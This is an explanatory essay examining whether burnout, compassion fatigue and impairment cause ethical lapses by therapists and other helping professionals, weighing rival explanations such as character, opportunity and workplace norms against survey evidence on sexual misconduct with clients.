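# Burnout, compassion fatigue and impairment as causes of ethical lapses by helping professionals, and what could take their place in AI systems

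## What burnout and impairment are, and how they could lead to misconduct

Therapists, doctors, nurses, teachers and social workers work in the helping professions, in which people in need place themselves in the care of someone with training and authority. Most of these professionals do what their role requires, but some do not. For example, a therapist forgets sessions, a teacher humiliates a pupil in front of the class, or a doctor starts an affair with a patient. An "ethical lapse" is any such breach of a professional's duties to the person served, from careless neglect to deliberate exploitation.

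People often explain a professional's misconduct by the condition he or she was in at the time. The therapist was burnt out, the surgeon drank, the teacher's marriage was breaking up. If this explanation is right, shorter hours, sick leave and treatment programmes protect clients, but if it is wrong, or right only for minor lapses, these measures leave the most dangerous professionals at work and give them an excuse. Many people now consult AI systems as they might consult a tutor or a counsellor. The conduct of these systems can worsen too, but the cause must be something other than exhaustion, drinking or trouble at home.

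### Burnout, compassion fatigue and impairment

The word "burnout" entered the scientific literature in the 1970s, when the clinical psychologist Herbert Freudenberger used it for what he saw in staff who worked with chronic drug users. At about the same time, the social psychologist Christina Maslach interviewed human service workers. Many of them, according to *Should Burnout Be Conceptualized as a Mental Disorder?*, were emotionally exhausted, cynical about their patients and doubtful of their own competence. Her questionnaire, the Maslach Burnout Inventory, followed in 1981. *Burnout* (Bianchi, Swingler and Schonfeld, 2024) credits it with establishing the three components of burnout that most researchers still use.

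Burnout, as used here, is a lasting response to chronic stress at work, and it has three parts. Emotional exhaustion is the feeling of being drained by one's work. Depersonalisation is a detached or callous attitude to clients, patients or pupils. McCormack, MacIntyre and colleagues (2018) write in *The Prevalence and Cause(s) of Burnout Among Applied Psychologists* that this part in particular can distance psychologists from the people they treat. Reduced personal accomplishment is the sense that one no longer does the job well.

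The World Health Organization (WHO) defines burnout similarly in the current edition of its International Classification of Diseases. WHO's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) describes burnout as a result of chronic workplace stress that has not been managed successfully. WHO does not classify it as a medical condition and applies the term only to work. By that definition, a therapist whose marriage has collapsed may be miserable and unfit to see clients without being burnt out.

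The three parts of burnout do not always occur together. In one of the 29 studies that McCormack and colleagues reviewed, Ballenger-Browning and colleagues surveyed 97 mental health providers in the US military. Of these, 27 scored high on emotional exhaustion and 18 on depersonalisation, but only 4 reported a low sense of accomplishment. Some researchers see the parts as stages. *A systematic review including meta-analysis of work environment and burnout symptoms* describes a sequence in which exhaustion triggers depersonalisation, which lowers the sense of accomplishment, and that adds to the exhaustion.

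Researchers also disagree about what belongs in the definition. *When work interferes with life* recounts how a panel of 50 researchers and health professionals, set up by a European research network, agreed in 2021 on a definition that reduced burnout to exhaustion alone. *Mindful Self-Compassion as an Antidote to Burnout for Mental Health Practitioners* (Lyon and Galbraith, 2023) uses a wider model with four parts: exhaustion, mental distance from work, poor memory and concentration, and uncontrollable emotional reactions such as anger or sadness.

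How burnout is defined affects what studies of misconduct can show. If callousness is part of the definition, a survey finding that burnt-out teachers treat their pupils coldly is partly circular, because coldness helped classify them as burnt out. The same problem arises when a scale counts uncontrolled anger as a symptom and the lapse being studied is shouting. Emotional exhaustion is a better measure for this purpose, because a person can feel drained without treating anyone differently.

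Burnout is also a matter of degree. On the questionnaire that Lyon and Galbraith used, people rate 33 statements from 1 to 5, and an average of 3.02 or more counts as likely burnout. Any estimate of how many professionals are burnt out depends on such cut-offs. Lyon and Galbraith cite an estimate of 40 per cent for mental health practitioners, from a review of 62 studies in 33 countries.

Compassion fatigue is a reduced capacity to care that comes from prolonged contact with other people's suffering. Secondary traumatic stress is a narrower condition in which someone who hears about another person's trauma, often repeatedly and in detail, develops symptoms like that person's, such as intrusive images, poor sleep and avoidance of reminders. Vicarious traumatisation is a related but slower change in how the listener sees other people and the world.

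Writers do not always distinguish between these terms, and the conditions often occur together. They differ mainly in their source. A tax inspector can burn out, but compassion fatigue requires contact with someone who is suffering, and secondary traumatic stress requires exposure to another person's trauma. A child-protection worker with too many cases may well have all three. Devilly and colleagues tried to separate them in a survey of 152 Australian mental health workers, which is also included in the review by McCormack and colleagues. Burnout contributed more to the therapists' distress than secondary traumatic stress or vicarious traumatisation did, and exposure to traumatised patients made no difference to burnout. This is some reason to think that ordinary working conditions distress therapists more than the stories they hear, though it is only one survey, and it measured distress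 rather than conduct.

Impairment is a condition such as illness, addiction or acute distress that leaves a professional unable to practise safely. Burnout, compassion fatigue and secondary traumatic stress become impairment only when they are severe enough to make the work unsafe, and where that point lies is usually a matter of judgement. Many burnt-out therapists still practise safely. Professionals can also be impaired without feeling unwell, as may happen to a surgeon in the early stages of dementia.

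### Three kinds of lapse

Exhaustion might well explain a forgotten appointment but have nothing to do with a seduction, so it helps to divide lapses by what the professional does. Neglect is failure to give the care or attention that the role requires, such as leaving a test result unread, cancelling a third session in a row, or not asking why a pupil has stopped speaking. Carelessness falls in the same category, and neither requires a motive. Harsh treatment is active and includes shouting, sarcasm, humiliation and rough handling. Professionals often do it in anger and gain little from it beyond a moment's relief. Exploitation is using the person served to get something, such as sex, money, drugs or admiration, and it usually takes time and some secrecy.

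Therapists also distinguish boundary crossings from boundary violations. A crossing is a harmless departure from the usual limits of the role, such as accepting a small gift at the end of treatment. A violation is a harmful departure, and the standard example is sexual contact with a client. Most violations exploit the client, even when the therapist sincerely believes he is in love.

Warnings about the ethical dangers of burnout and distress are often about neglect. *Creating a Community of Care*, from the Society of Clinical Psychology, a division of the American Psychological Association (APA), says that distress does not automatically lead to violations but may raise the risk of "serious ethical lapses". Its examples are work mistakes, missed deadlines, basic care left undone, frequent cancellations and working while intoxicated, and they include no seduction or fraud. Simionato, Simpson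 and Reid go further in *Burnout as an ethical issue in psychotherapy*, calling burnout "a common feature of unintentional misconduct among psychotherapists". The word "unintentional" excludes most exploitation. They also did not measure how common burnout is in such cases, and their claim is an informed judgement based on a narrative review of literature they selected.

### What professional codes require

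Professional bodies have made it a duty to guard against impairment. Under Standard 2.06 of APA's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017), psychologists must not begin an activity if they know, or should know, that their personal problems are substantially likely to prevent them from doing it competently. The threshold is lower once they are working. When they become aware of personal problems that *may* interfere with their duties, they must take appropriate measures, such as consulting a colleague or getting help, and decide whether to limit, suspend or end their work.

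The phrase "should know" means that a psychologist who never noticed he was unfit can still be in breach. The standard does not name burnout, but McCormack and colleagues argue that it is a personal problem the standard covers and that psychologists therefore have an ethical duty to deal with it. They also quote the Canadian code for psychologists, which is more explicit and calls for self-care to avoid conditions that could impair judgement, including burnout and addictions.

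The 2017 code treats personal problems chiefly as a threat to the quality of the work. It addresses them in standard 2.06, which is about competence. Standard 3.08, which prohibits psychologists from exploiting clients, students and others over whom they have authority, doesn't mention the psychologist's state of mind. Like any such rule, 2.06 depends first on psychologists judging their own fitness to work, when that judgement may itself be impaired.

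A draft revision, APA's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), ties personal state to conduct more directly. Its standard 1.05 would require psychologists to act promptly on challenges that could influence their "ethical decision-making" or their professional behaviour, "including issues such as substance abuse, illness, or emotional distress". It would also require them to seek regular feedback from peers, which partly addresses the problem of self-diagnosis. Session listings in APA's *Ethics Committee Presents* suggest that the revision was still in progress when APA planned its August 2026 convention.

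Other helping professions have similar rules. The American Counseling Association is revising its code too and expects to publish the final text in autumn 2026. What appears to be the comment draft would bar counsellors who are "physically, mentally, or emotionally impaired" from taking on or continuing with a client. It would also have counsellors help colleagues recognise their own impairment. Under the *Model Code of Ethics for Educators*, teachers should look after their mental, physical and emotional health and take appropriate measures when personal problems may interfere with their work.

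These rules show how widely the professions believe that impairment causes misconduct, but they are not evidence that it does. A duty to stop work when unfit makes sense even if the danger is small, or if the only danger is bad work rather than misconduct.

### Four routes from state to lapse

If exhaustion, addiction and personal crisis do cause lapses, they could do so in at least four ways, which lead to different kinds of lapse.

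**Weakened self-control.** Professionals regularly have impulses to snap at someone, skip a form or leave early, and resisting them takes effort. Lyon and Galbraith use a definition of exhaustion in which the person is so worn out that they regulate their thoughts and emotions less well. An exhausted professional may then act on an impulse they would have resisted before they were exhausted. A related theory holds that self-control runs down with use, though attempts to replicate the laboratory experiments behind it have had mixed results.

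In an invented example, a primary-school teacher has covered for two absent colleagues all week. On Monday a boy taps his ruler on the desk, and she moves him to another seat. On Friday afternoon he does it again, and she tells him in front of the class that he is stupid. She is ashamed before the bell rings. Lapses caused by this kind of tiredness are sudden, short and contrary to the person's own standards. It is much harder to see how it would explain a deception that takes months.

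**Withdrawal and callousness.** Caring about people takes energy, and exhausted professionals can save energy by caring less. Lyon and Galbraith describe mental distance as an attempt to reduce exhaustion by detaching oneself from work. The detachment brings relief, so it becomes a habit, and the professional starts to see people as cases. The professional then does the bare minimum, a consequence that McCormack and colleagues take from Maslach's work. Indifference may later turn into contempt for clients who ask for more.

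Imagine a doctor in a busy clinic who has stopped asking follow-up questions. A woman comes in with a headache and leaves four minutes later with painkillers. Two years ago he would have asked when the headaches began and examined her eyes. Unlike the teacher, he doesn't struggle with himself over this, and he feels no shame because he no longer feels much about his patients. He is likely to neglect them, and to be somewhat cold and sarcastic.

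**Using the client to meet the professional's own needs.** This route begins when something is missing from the professional's own life. A therapist who is divorced, bereaved or lonely spends time alone, several times a week, with clients who trust him and are grateful to him. He starts to look forward to seeing one of them. He lets her sessions run over, then tells her about his own troubles, then answers her messages at night. Each step is small, and he can find a clinical reason for it. Long before the relationship becomes sexual, he has told himself that this case is different.

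*This couldn't happen to me* (2003), a discussion of sexual misconduct for clinicians, lists risk factors for therapists, including their own life crises, a tendency to idealise a "special" patient, an inability to set limits, and denial that boundary problems could arise at all. The list comes from the authors' experience as consultants, supported by the professional literature. Consultants see therapists who are in trouble, but not the far larger number who went through a crisis such as divorce and kept to their limits, so the list does not show how much a life crisis raises the risk.

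Burnout doesn't explain this route to misconduct well, because a burnt-out therapist wants less involvement with his clients, while the therapist in the example wants more with one of them. Reports that group burnout and life crises together as "stress" obscure these opposite effects.

**Judgement clouded by alcohol, drugs or illness.** Intoxication, withdrawal, mania, severe depression and dementia all affect how a person perceives a situation and decides what to do. A professional may misread the situation, miss a risk or lose an inhibition, and the same condition makes it harder for him to notice that anything is wrong. For example, an anaesthetist who takes sedatives to sleep between night shifts might arrive at work with some still in his blood, misread a label and draw up the wrong dose. If a nurse asked whether he was all right, he could say yes and believe it.

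Most lapses caused this way would be dangerous carelessness, though a manic therapist might well make sexual advances that he would never make when healthy. Addiction can also lead to exploitation by creating a need. A nurse who steals a patient's morphine may be thinking clearly but need the drug, so her case is similar to that of the therapist who needed company.

### Rival explanations

One alternative explanation is that lapses come from lasting character. Psychologists distinguish a state, a passing condition such as exhaustion, from a trait, a lasting disposition such as narcissism. Some people enter the helping professions with little empathy or a strong sense of entitlement, or because the work gives them access to people who cannot easily resist or complain. They would offend even when rested and happy. The two explanations can be true of different people, and a British classification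 of disciplined health and care workers includes both the self-serving and the depleted.

Another explanation for misconduct is opportunity. Helping professionals have authority and work alone with people who are dependent, often frightened, and not always believed. Where no colleague or supervisor looks in, a lapse has few consequences for the professional and can go on for years. In a survey of 562 licensed American psychologists by Ackerley and colleagues, summarised by McCormack and colleagues, those in private practice were less exhausted and less detached from clients than those in agencies. Di Benedetto and Swadling found no difference by setting among 167 psychologists in Australia. Neither survey measured misconduct. But a therapist alone in private practice has more opportunity to exploit clients unseen and is, if anything, less burnt out, so the two explanations predict misconduct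 in different settings.

People also do what their colleagues do and what their managers want. A new nurse on a ward where everyone ignores call bells learns to ignore them too. In a school where teachers have long been sarcastic with students, sarcasm is accepted as discipline. Boccio and colleagues surveyed 291 school psychologists, in a study also included in the review by McCormack and colleagues, and found that administrators frequently pressured psychologists to act unethically or illegally. If an exhausted psychologist gives in, the pressure alone may be the cause.

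Finally, professionals may start to attribute a lapse to exhaustion only after it has happened. Those facing a disciplinary panel have good reasons to mention burnout, since it attracts sympathy, suggests that the conduct was out of character, and can be cured. They may not be lying. People who have done something shameful look for a reason they can live with, and most of them will have been tired at some point in the months before. Unlike the others, this explanation accounts only for why case files often mention exhaustion, and leaves open what caused the lapse.

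### What each account predicts

These accounts lead to different expectations about who offends, when, how often, and whether rest or treatment would put an end to it.

| Account | Who offends | When | How often | Would rest or treatment stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened self-control | Almost anyone, if drained enough | At the end of long shifts, weeks or terms | Often, in small ways | Yes, and quickly |
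| Withdrawal and callousness | People who have been burnt out for a long time | After months of overwork, with gradual worsening | Daily, with most clients | Partly; less so once detachment is a habit |
| Meeting one's own needs | Lonely or bereaved professionals in close contact with clients | After a loss or crisis | Rarely, typically with one client | Perhaps, if help comes early |
| Clouded judgement | People with an addiction or illness | While intoxicated, in withdrawal or unwell | In clusters, for as long as the condition lasts | Yes, while recovery holds |
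| Lasting character | A small minority with particular traits | At any time, rested or tired | Repeatedly, with several victims | No |
| Opportunity and isolation | People who work unobserved with dependent clients | Whenever nobody is looking | More often the weaker the oversight | No, but supervision would |
| Workplace norms | Most staff in some institutions, few in others | Once a newcomer has settled in | Routinely, and in front of colleagues | No, but new management might |
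| Exhaustion as an excuse | No prediction of its own | Talk of exhaustion begins after discovery | No prediction of its own | No |

Burnout is at most one of several causes of the gravest lapses. If about 40 per cent of mental health practitioners are burnt out, and burnout alone were enough to make a therapist exploit clients, exploitation would be routine in every clinic. Burnout alone could still be enough to cause small acts of neglect, because those may be that common. High rates of burnout also weaken the observation by Simionato and colleagues that burnout is a common feature of misconduct, since a condition that affects two in five practitioners will be a common feature of almost anything they do.

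Whether a therapist's misconduct was repeated is a fairly good indication of whether it came from a temporary state or from his character. A therapist who exploited one client in the year of his divorce fits the third route, but one who exploited five clients over twenty years, through good times and bad, does not, even if he was in distress when the fifth complained. A single known victim is weaker evidence of a temporary state than it seems, since most victims may never have come forward.

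The effect of treatment seems the most direct test of whether impairment causes misconduct, but it is hard to isolate because programmes for impaired professionals tend to combine treatment with monitoring, such as drug tests, a supervisor, or a chaperone for consultations. If participants then behave well, the reason may be that they recovered or that they lost the opportunity to misbehave. Telling the two apart would require knowing what happened after the monitoring ended.

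### Reverse causation and confounding

Most research on these questions is correlational. Researchers typically survey a few hundred professionals about their exhaustion and their behavior, and find that those who report more exhaustion also report more lapses. This pattern would appear if exhaustion caused lapses, but it could also have other explanations.

In reverse causation, misconduct or a complaint about it leads to burnout, instead of burnout leading to misconduct. Suppose a patient complains about a doctor, and the investigation takes a year, during which he sleeps badly, dreads going to work and becomes wary of patients. If he filled in a questionnaire at the end of that year, he would score as burnt out and report a complaint against him, and a careless reader would conclude that burnout led to the complaint. Misconduct can also lead to burnout without a complaint. A teacher who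 shouts at her class may make it more unruly, which wears her out. A therapist's affair with a client may end his marriage, and his file then lists the divorce as the crisis that preceded his downfall. McCormack and colleagues, following Maslach and Leiter, list ethical conflicts at work among the sources of burnout, so having to act against one's conscience may itself be exhausting.

In confounding, a third factor causes both exhaustion and lapses. Workload is the obvious candidate. A doctor who sees forty patients in a day will be tired and will give each patient too little time, but a rested colleague with the same schedule would have no more time for each patient.

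A hypothetical example shows how strongly burnout can appear to cause neglect when it has no effect. Suppose 100 doctors work in overloaded clinics, where 60 are burnt out, and another 100 work in well-staffed clinics, where 20 are burnt out. Half of the doctors in the overloaded clinics neglect patients, compared with a tenth in the well-staffed ones, and within each type of clinic burnt-out doctors are as likely to do so as their colleagues. If a researcher pools the two groups, 32 of the 80 burnt-out doctors (40 per cent) neglect patients, compared with 28 of the other 120 (23 per cent). The burnt-out doctors are 1.7 times as likely to neglect patients in the pooled data only because more of them work in overloaded clinics.

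Pressure from superiors can also produce a correlation between exhaustion and misconduct. In the survey by Boccio and colleagues, school psychologists under more administrative pressure to act unethically were also more exhausted and more eager to quit. If some of them gave in to the pressure, exhaustion and misconduct would occur together in that group even if neither affected the other.

Character can also be the third factor. How likely this is depends on what causes burnout, and specialists disagree about that. Lyon and Galbraith trace it to an imbalance between the demands of a job and the resources for meeting them, with perfectionism, anxiety and low confidence as additional contributors. Bianchi and colleagues cite meta-analyses (pooled results from many studies) in which job stressors predict burnout "only tenuously". If they are right, much of what burnout questionnaires measure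 must have other causes, such as depression, troubles at home or a lasting tendency to feel bad. An irritable teacher may score high on exhaustion and also be harsh with pupils, and would do both even in an easier job. Some people are also more willing than others to admit to anything unflattering, so they will report both more exhaustion and more lapses in an anonymous survey.

To narrow down these possibilities, researchers can question the same people several times to see whether exhaustion or misconduct comes first, which is especially important if burnout develops in stages. They can also compare professionals with the same workload, or get information about conduct from patients, pupils or files rather than from the professionals themselves. Better still, they can change the supposed cause, by tiring volunteers in a laboratory or reducing exhaustion in one randomly chosen group of staff,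 and see whether conduct changes. Researchers cannot randomly assign therapists to life crises such as divorce, so evidence on whether these crises lead to misconduct has to come from therapists' own reports and from case files that record what happened first.

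## Surveys of therapists on their distress and their conduct

If exhaustion or a personal crisis leads therapists to mistreat clients, distressed therapists should report more misconduct than their colleagues. Many surveys measure therapists' distress, and many others cover misconduct, mostly sexual contact with clients. Very few cover both in the same people, so the argument depends largely on comparing the two sets of surveys.

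### How distressed therapists are

Distress is common among therapists. McCormack and colleagues cite a 2016 British Psychological Society report in which 70 per cent of psychotherapists found their job stressful and 46 per cent reported depression. They also reviewed Acker's survey of 460 American mental health workers, in which 56 per cent reported moderate to high emotional exhaustion and half intended to leave their role.

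Estimates of burnout vary widely. Van Hoy (2024), in *Burnout and subjective well-being among psychotherapists during the COVID-19 pandemic*, cites rates of 6 to 54 per cent among psychotherapists across countries. Hammond, Crowther and Drummond (2018), in *A Thematic Inquiry into the Burnout Experience of Australian Solo-Practicing Clinical Psychologists*, give a range of 8 to 40 per cent for clinical psychologists. Van Hoy suspects that culture, personality and social support account for some of the spread. Different cut-offs for burnout probably also contribute.

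Therapists connect exhaustion with poor care. Hammond and colleagues describe focus groups in which 28 substance abuse counsellors in Kentucky discussed burnout. The counsellors said its consequences included poor client care and a reversal of roles, in which the client presumably ends up looking after the counsellor. McCormack and colleagues summarise Garcia and colleagues' survey of 137 American therapists, in which high exhaustion affected the quality of service.

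Opinions like these are hard to use as evidence of cause, and so are answers to survey questions about whether therapists have ever worked while too distressed to be effective, or whether their distress has harmed a client. These questions ask about distress and the lapse together. A therapist who answers yes has already decided that distress was to blame, while one who did equally poor work out of laziness or ignorance has no reason to answer yes. The answers show how many therapists have knowingly worked when they were unfit, which is itself a breach of their code, but they can't show whether distressed therapists treat clients worse than other therapists do.

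Patients' recovery would be a better measure, because researchers can measure it with symptom scores instead of relying on therapists' accounts of themselves. If the patients of burnt-out therapists recovered less well than similar patients of other therapists, that would be good evidence that burnout makes treatment less effective. It would be weak evidence about therapists' ethics, because a scrupulous therapist may have patients who do not improve, and a patient whose therapist is exploiting her may report feeling better for months.

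### How many therapists admit sexual contact with clients

Researchers have surveyed sexual contact more than any other kind of misconduct by therapists. *Sexual boundary violations* (2007), a British review of research on health professionals, describes many of these surveys, including all but the last in the table below. The last is a survey of Australian practitioners from Dickeson's *Boundary Violations* (2019), a master's research project in clinical psychology.

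| Therapists surveyed | Year published | Replies | Share who admitted sexual contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| US psychiatrists | 1986 | 1,423 of 5,574 | 7.1% of men, 3.1% of women |
| US psychotherapists | 1988 | 395 of 1,000 | 3.5% of men and 2.3% of women during therapy; 14.2% and 4.7% with former clients |
| US psychologists | 1998 | 596 of 1,000 | 8%, mostly after therapy had ended |
| Psychotherapists and social workers in Alaska | 2001 | 151 of 375 | 4% with current clients, 6% with former clients |
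| US psychologists | 2003 | 368 of 1,000 | 2% |
| Australian mental health workers | 2019 | 275 of 6,163 | 0.7% |

The surveys define sexual contact differently, and only some count former clients, so the figures are roughly comparable at best. *A Cautionary Tale About Boundary Violations in Psychodynamic Psychotherapy and Psychoanalysis* reports rates of 0.9 to 12 per cent across self-report surveys, with a median of about 6 per cent, and estimates that male therapists offend about three times as often as female therapists.

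The share of therapists who admit sexual contact with clients has fallen since the 1970s. Dickeson's explanation is that the professions have condemned such contact more and more openly, and that many more therapists are now women, who report it much less often than men. Women received 20 per cent of American psychology doctorates in 1970 and 72 per cent in 2005. If, hypothetically, 10 per cent of male therapists and 2 per cent of female therapists offend, the overall rate is 8.4 per cent in a profession that is 80 per cent male and 4.2 per cent in one that is 28 per cent male. In this example the change in membership alone halves the rate, but actual rates have also fallen among men and women separately.

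The 2007 review's less comfortable explanation is that therapists may have become more careful to hide what they do as the penalties have grown. It recommends reading all such surveys as studies of what people report, and probably as considerable underestimates of what they do.

None of these explanations involves how tired or unhappy therapists were. If distress were the main cause of sexual contact, a real fall of this size would mean that therapists had become far less distressed since the 1970s, but recent surveys find high rates of burnout.

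Other sources suggest that offenders are more common than the admissions imply. In a British survey by Garrett, described in the 2007 review, 38 per cent of clinical psychologists knew of a colleague in their profession who had been sexually involved with a patient. That figure overstates the problem, because hundreds of people can know of the same notorious case. The *National Survey of Psychologists' Sexual and Physical Abuse History* found that 4.6 per cent of the 153 female psychologists and 2.2 per cent of the 137 male psychologists had been sexually involved with a therapist or counsellor of their own. They had less to fear from admitting this than an offender would, but the number of offenders is still uncertain because one therapist may have exploited several of them.

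Most therapists who feel attracted to a client do not act on it. Rodolfa and colleagues surveyed 386 psychologists at American university counselling centres, and only 12 per cent had never been attracted to a client, while 4 per cent reported sexual intimacies with one. Distress at the time could explain why a few therapists act on their attraction, but so could a lasting lack of restraint.

### One client or several

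Repeated offending points to lasting character more than to a passing crisis, and the surveys differ on how many offenders repeat the act.

One of the earliest surveys, by Holroyd and Brodsky in 1977, suggests that most therapists who have sex with a patient do so again. The Jung Page's *Lust, Love and Countertransference* quotes a later summary of it, which says that 80 per cent of the psychologists who had had intercourse with a patient "repeated it". The summary doesn't specify whether this was with the same patient or another. The same research found that offenders were often having personal difficulties. The two findings fit a therapist with long-standing problems at least as well as one who was briefly overwhelmed. It would also help to know how many of the psychologists who never touched a patient were having personal difficulties, since most surveys find that a great many therapists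 are. Summaries of this survey should be treated with some caution, because the one quoted on the Jung Page gives the share of men with any erotic contact as 10.9 per cent, whereas the 2007 review gives 6 per cent.

Lamb and colleagues got a different result in 1994, when they asked American psychologists about sexual relationships with clients after therapy had ended. Of 327 respondents, 21 had had at least one. Based on the reported percentages, about 15 of them had one such relationship, four had two, one had five and one had ten. Two psychologists therefore accounted for 15 of the 38 relationships.

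So a temporary state could explain most of the offenders in Lamb's survey and still leave a large share of the harm unexplained. Supporting therapists through a divorce might stop some of the 15, but it would do little to protect the clients of the psychologist who had ten such relationships.

### Distress and sexual contact in the same therapists

Jackson and Nuttall (2001), in *A relationship between childhood sexual abuse and professional sexual misconduct*, measured both distress and conduct in a random national sample of 323 mental health practitioners. Among men who reported severe sexual abuse in childhood and also had a high level of psychological distress, three out of five reported sexual boundary violations with clients.

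This result may be based on only five men, three of whom had offended. In the *National Survey of Psychologists' Sexual and Physical Abuse History*, at most 16 per cent of male psychologists had been sexually abused as children. If about half of Jackson and Nuttall's sample were men, around 25 of them would have been abused, and only some of those would have been both severely abused and highly distressed. If the group was five men, one different answer would have changed the result to two in five or four in five, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent.

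The finding also concerns a lasting history combined with a current state, so it cannot show the effect of distress alone. Jackson and Nuttall advise clinicians at high risk to get personal therapy, avoid the isolation of private practice and obtain continuing supervision. The last two measures would reduce the opportunity for misconduct whether or not distress causes it.

Correlations between distress and sexual contact with clients are easy to misread because such contact is so rare. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 therapists are highly distressed, and that 40 of the 1,000 have had sexual contact with a client, including 34 of the distressed. The correlation is 0.33, which many readers would call moderate. Yet 17 per cent of the distressed therapists have had such contact, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of the others, so the distressed are more than 20 times as likely to have done it. Even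 if all 40 offenders were distressed, the correlation would reach only 0.41, so 0.33 is a very strong link in this case. Distress would still be nearly useless for identifying offenders, because 166 of the 200 distressed therapists have had no sexual contact with a client.

Andreopoulos (2017), in *The role of gender, sexual trauma and psychopathology*, studied a broader range of psychological problems in an anonymous survey of psychotherapists. Men had a higher risk of sexual boundary violations than women, and sexual problems were the only type of psychological problem measured that predicted the risk. This counts against the idea that distress in general leads to sexual misconduct, because other types of problem should then have predicted it too. Sexual problems are also close in content to such violations, so some of the link may come from asking about similar things twice.

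Therapists' experiences during training may matter too. In a 1979 survey by Pope, Levenson and Schover, 23 per cent of women who had had sex with one of their educators as students reported having sexual contact later as professionals, compared with 6 per cent of other women. There are several possible explanations that do not involve current exhaustion. The women may have learnt from their teachers that such relationships were acceptable, or the teachers' abuse of power may have affected them in some other way. Some of the difference could also come from candour, since a woman who admits one of these things on a questionnaire is probably readier to admit the other.

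### A survey of 275 Australian practitioners

Dickeson's survey is unusually detailed about the practitioners and their conduct. He emailed invitations to 6,163 addresses from public listings of therapists and advertised online. Of the 358 people who began the survey, 275 finished it. Dickeson puts the response rate at about 5 per cent, though some addresses were probably dead and some recipients forwarded the invitation. About three-quarters of those who finished were women, their average age was 50, and 42 per cent worked alone in private practice.

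Only two of them, both men, admitted to having had sex with a client. Another 13 had flirted or drunk alcohol with one, 12 had formed a social relationship with a client, and 51 had initiated a hug. Two cases are far too few to analyse, so Dickeson measured how inclined practitioners were to violate boundaries, using three questionnaires:

- The Boundary Violations Propensity Questionnaire describes 11 situations in which a practitioner makes a doubtful decision. Respondents rate how likely they would be to do the same.
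- The Sexual Boundary Violation Index asks how often respondents have had certain thoughts or done certain things, such as thinking that a romance with the therapist would help the client.
- The Boundaries in Practice Scale asks respondents to judge how ethical various actions are. In one of its examples, a therapist under a lot of personal stress tells a client about his or her own problems.

Practitioners who admitted to flirting, drinking or having sex with a client, or to a social relationship with one, scored higher on all three questionnaires, which is some evidence that they measure something real. However, the three correlated only moderately with one another. Most people also scored close to the minimum, so Dickeson was mainly comparing practitioners with fairly good standards.

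Dickeson based his predictions on a well-known clinical classification of offenders, whose types include the lovesick therapist in a life crisis. If that description holds generally, practitioners should be more inclined to violate boundaries when they are older, divorced, working alone, seeing clients for many hours a week and dissatisfied with their lives. Long hours and dissatisfaction each had a small link with the scores on two of the three questionnaires. Smout, who supervised the project, confirms in *Which therapists are most likely to violate professional boundaries?* that age, divorce and solo practice had none.

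Earlier research, which Dickeson reviews, had linked sexual contact with clients, or permissive attitudes towards it, to being older, divorced and in solo practice. The link with age may arise partly because therapists were asked whether they had *ever* had sexual contact with a client, and a therapist of 60 has had more years to do so than one of 30. Some of the divorces may have come after the sexual contact. Dickeson suggests a different reason for the change, that the older results reflected a permissive culture which the profession has since left behind.

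Dickeson then tested which characteristics still predicted a practitioner's scores when he considered several together. The table gives the additional percentage of the variation in scores that each characteristic explained. A dash means the addition was not statistically significant.

| Characteristic | Likelihood of doing the same | Past thoughts and behaviour | Ethical judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
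| Gender | 2.2 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Impulsivity | 4.3 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Experiential avoidance | 1.2 | – | 1.6 |
| Dissatisfaction with life | 1.6 | – | – |
| Weekly hours with clients | – | – | – |
| Narcissistic grandiosity | 5.6 | 6.8 | 4.1 |

Experiential avoidance is the habit of suppressing or escaping unpleasant thoughts and feelings. Narcissistic grandiosity is inflated self-assurance combined with a wish to dominate. Grandiosity added more to the variation explained than any other characteristic on all three questionnaires, though it was only just ahead of gender on the index of past thoughts and behaviour (6.8 against 6.6 per cent). Dickeson also entered it last, after any variation it shared with the other characteristics had been credited to them, so the table is more likely to understate its contribution than to overstate it.

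Dissatisfaction with life explained a further 1.6 per cent of the variation on one questionnaire, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.13, and weekly hours added nothing on any questionnaire. Dickeson thinks it plausible that therapists can reduce their risk of unethical conduct through self-care and better work-life balance, but his figures give that advice little support. They also give only limited support to a theory of character, since all the characteristics together explain less than a fifth of the variation.

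The survey did not measure burnout. Weekly hours are a poor substitute, because some people thrive on long hours. Dissatisfaction with life is also a poor substitute, because, according to Van Hoy, people's overall judgement of their lives is fairly stable, although income, work and other circumstances affect it. Dickeson did measure how strongly practitioners become distressed when they see others suffer, which might make someone prone to compassion fatigue. This tendency was not linked to any of the three questionnaires. Dickeson and Smout had found such a link in an earlier study of students, and Dickeson suggests that the most easily distressed people may leave before they become established.

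Dickeson, Roberts and Smout analysed men and women separately in the journal version, *Predicting boundary violation propensity among mental health professionals*. Among men, the independent predictors were grandiose and vulnerable narcissism, self-centredness and low concern for others. Among women, they were vulnerable narcissism, impulsivity, childhood adversity and a tendency to self-sacrifice. Long hours and dissatisfaction with life were not independent predictors in either group. But only 70 men took part, and Dickeson had calculated that an analysis with nine predictors needed 122 people, so the results for men could easily change in a larger sample.

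Vulnerable narcissism makes it harder to separate distress from character in these results, because it involves negative emotions and a strong need for recognition. A therapist in the middle of a painful divorce might score higher on it than he would have two years earlier, so part of what looks like character could be distress. Grandiosity and self-centredness are much harder to explain as distress.

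### Exhaustion and over-involvement

Hammond and colleagues report that, in Lee and colleagues' meta-analysis of American studies from 1988 to 2008, psychotherapists who were too involved with their clients were also more emotionally exhausted. This seems to contradict the idea that burnt-out therapists want less involvement with their clients.

The most likely reason is that over-involvement is tiring. A therapist who answers messages at midnight and feels personally responsible for every client will wear herself out. If so, exhaustion is a sign that boundaries have already weakened, and a supervisor who notices it has good reason to ask about them, even if rest alone would not restore those boundaries. Exhausted therapists may also lose the energy to refuse a demanding client. Correlations measured at a single point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

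### Who answers, what they admit and when it happened

Most therapists do not answer these surveys. In the 1986 survey of American psychiatrists, the 84 who admitted sexual contact were about 6 per cent of those who replied but only 1.5 per cent of those approached, and nobody knows how many of the 4,151 who did not reply had done the same. Offenders have an obvious reason not to reply. Exhausted therapists have a reason too, especially when the questionnaire takes an average of 34 minutes to complete, as Dickeson's did. If both groups stay away, and especially if therapists who are both exhausted and offending do, the link between exhaustion and misconduct will look weaker in a survey than it is.

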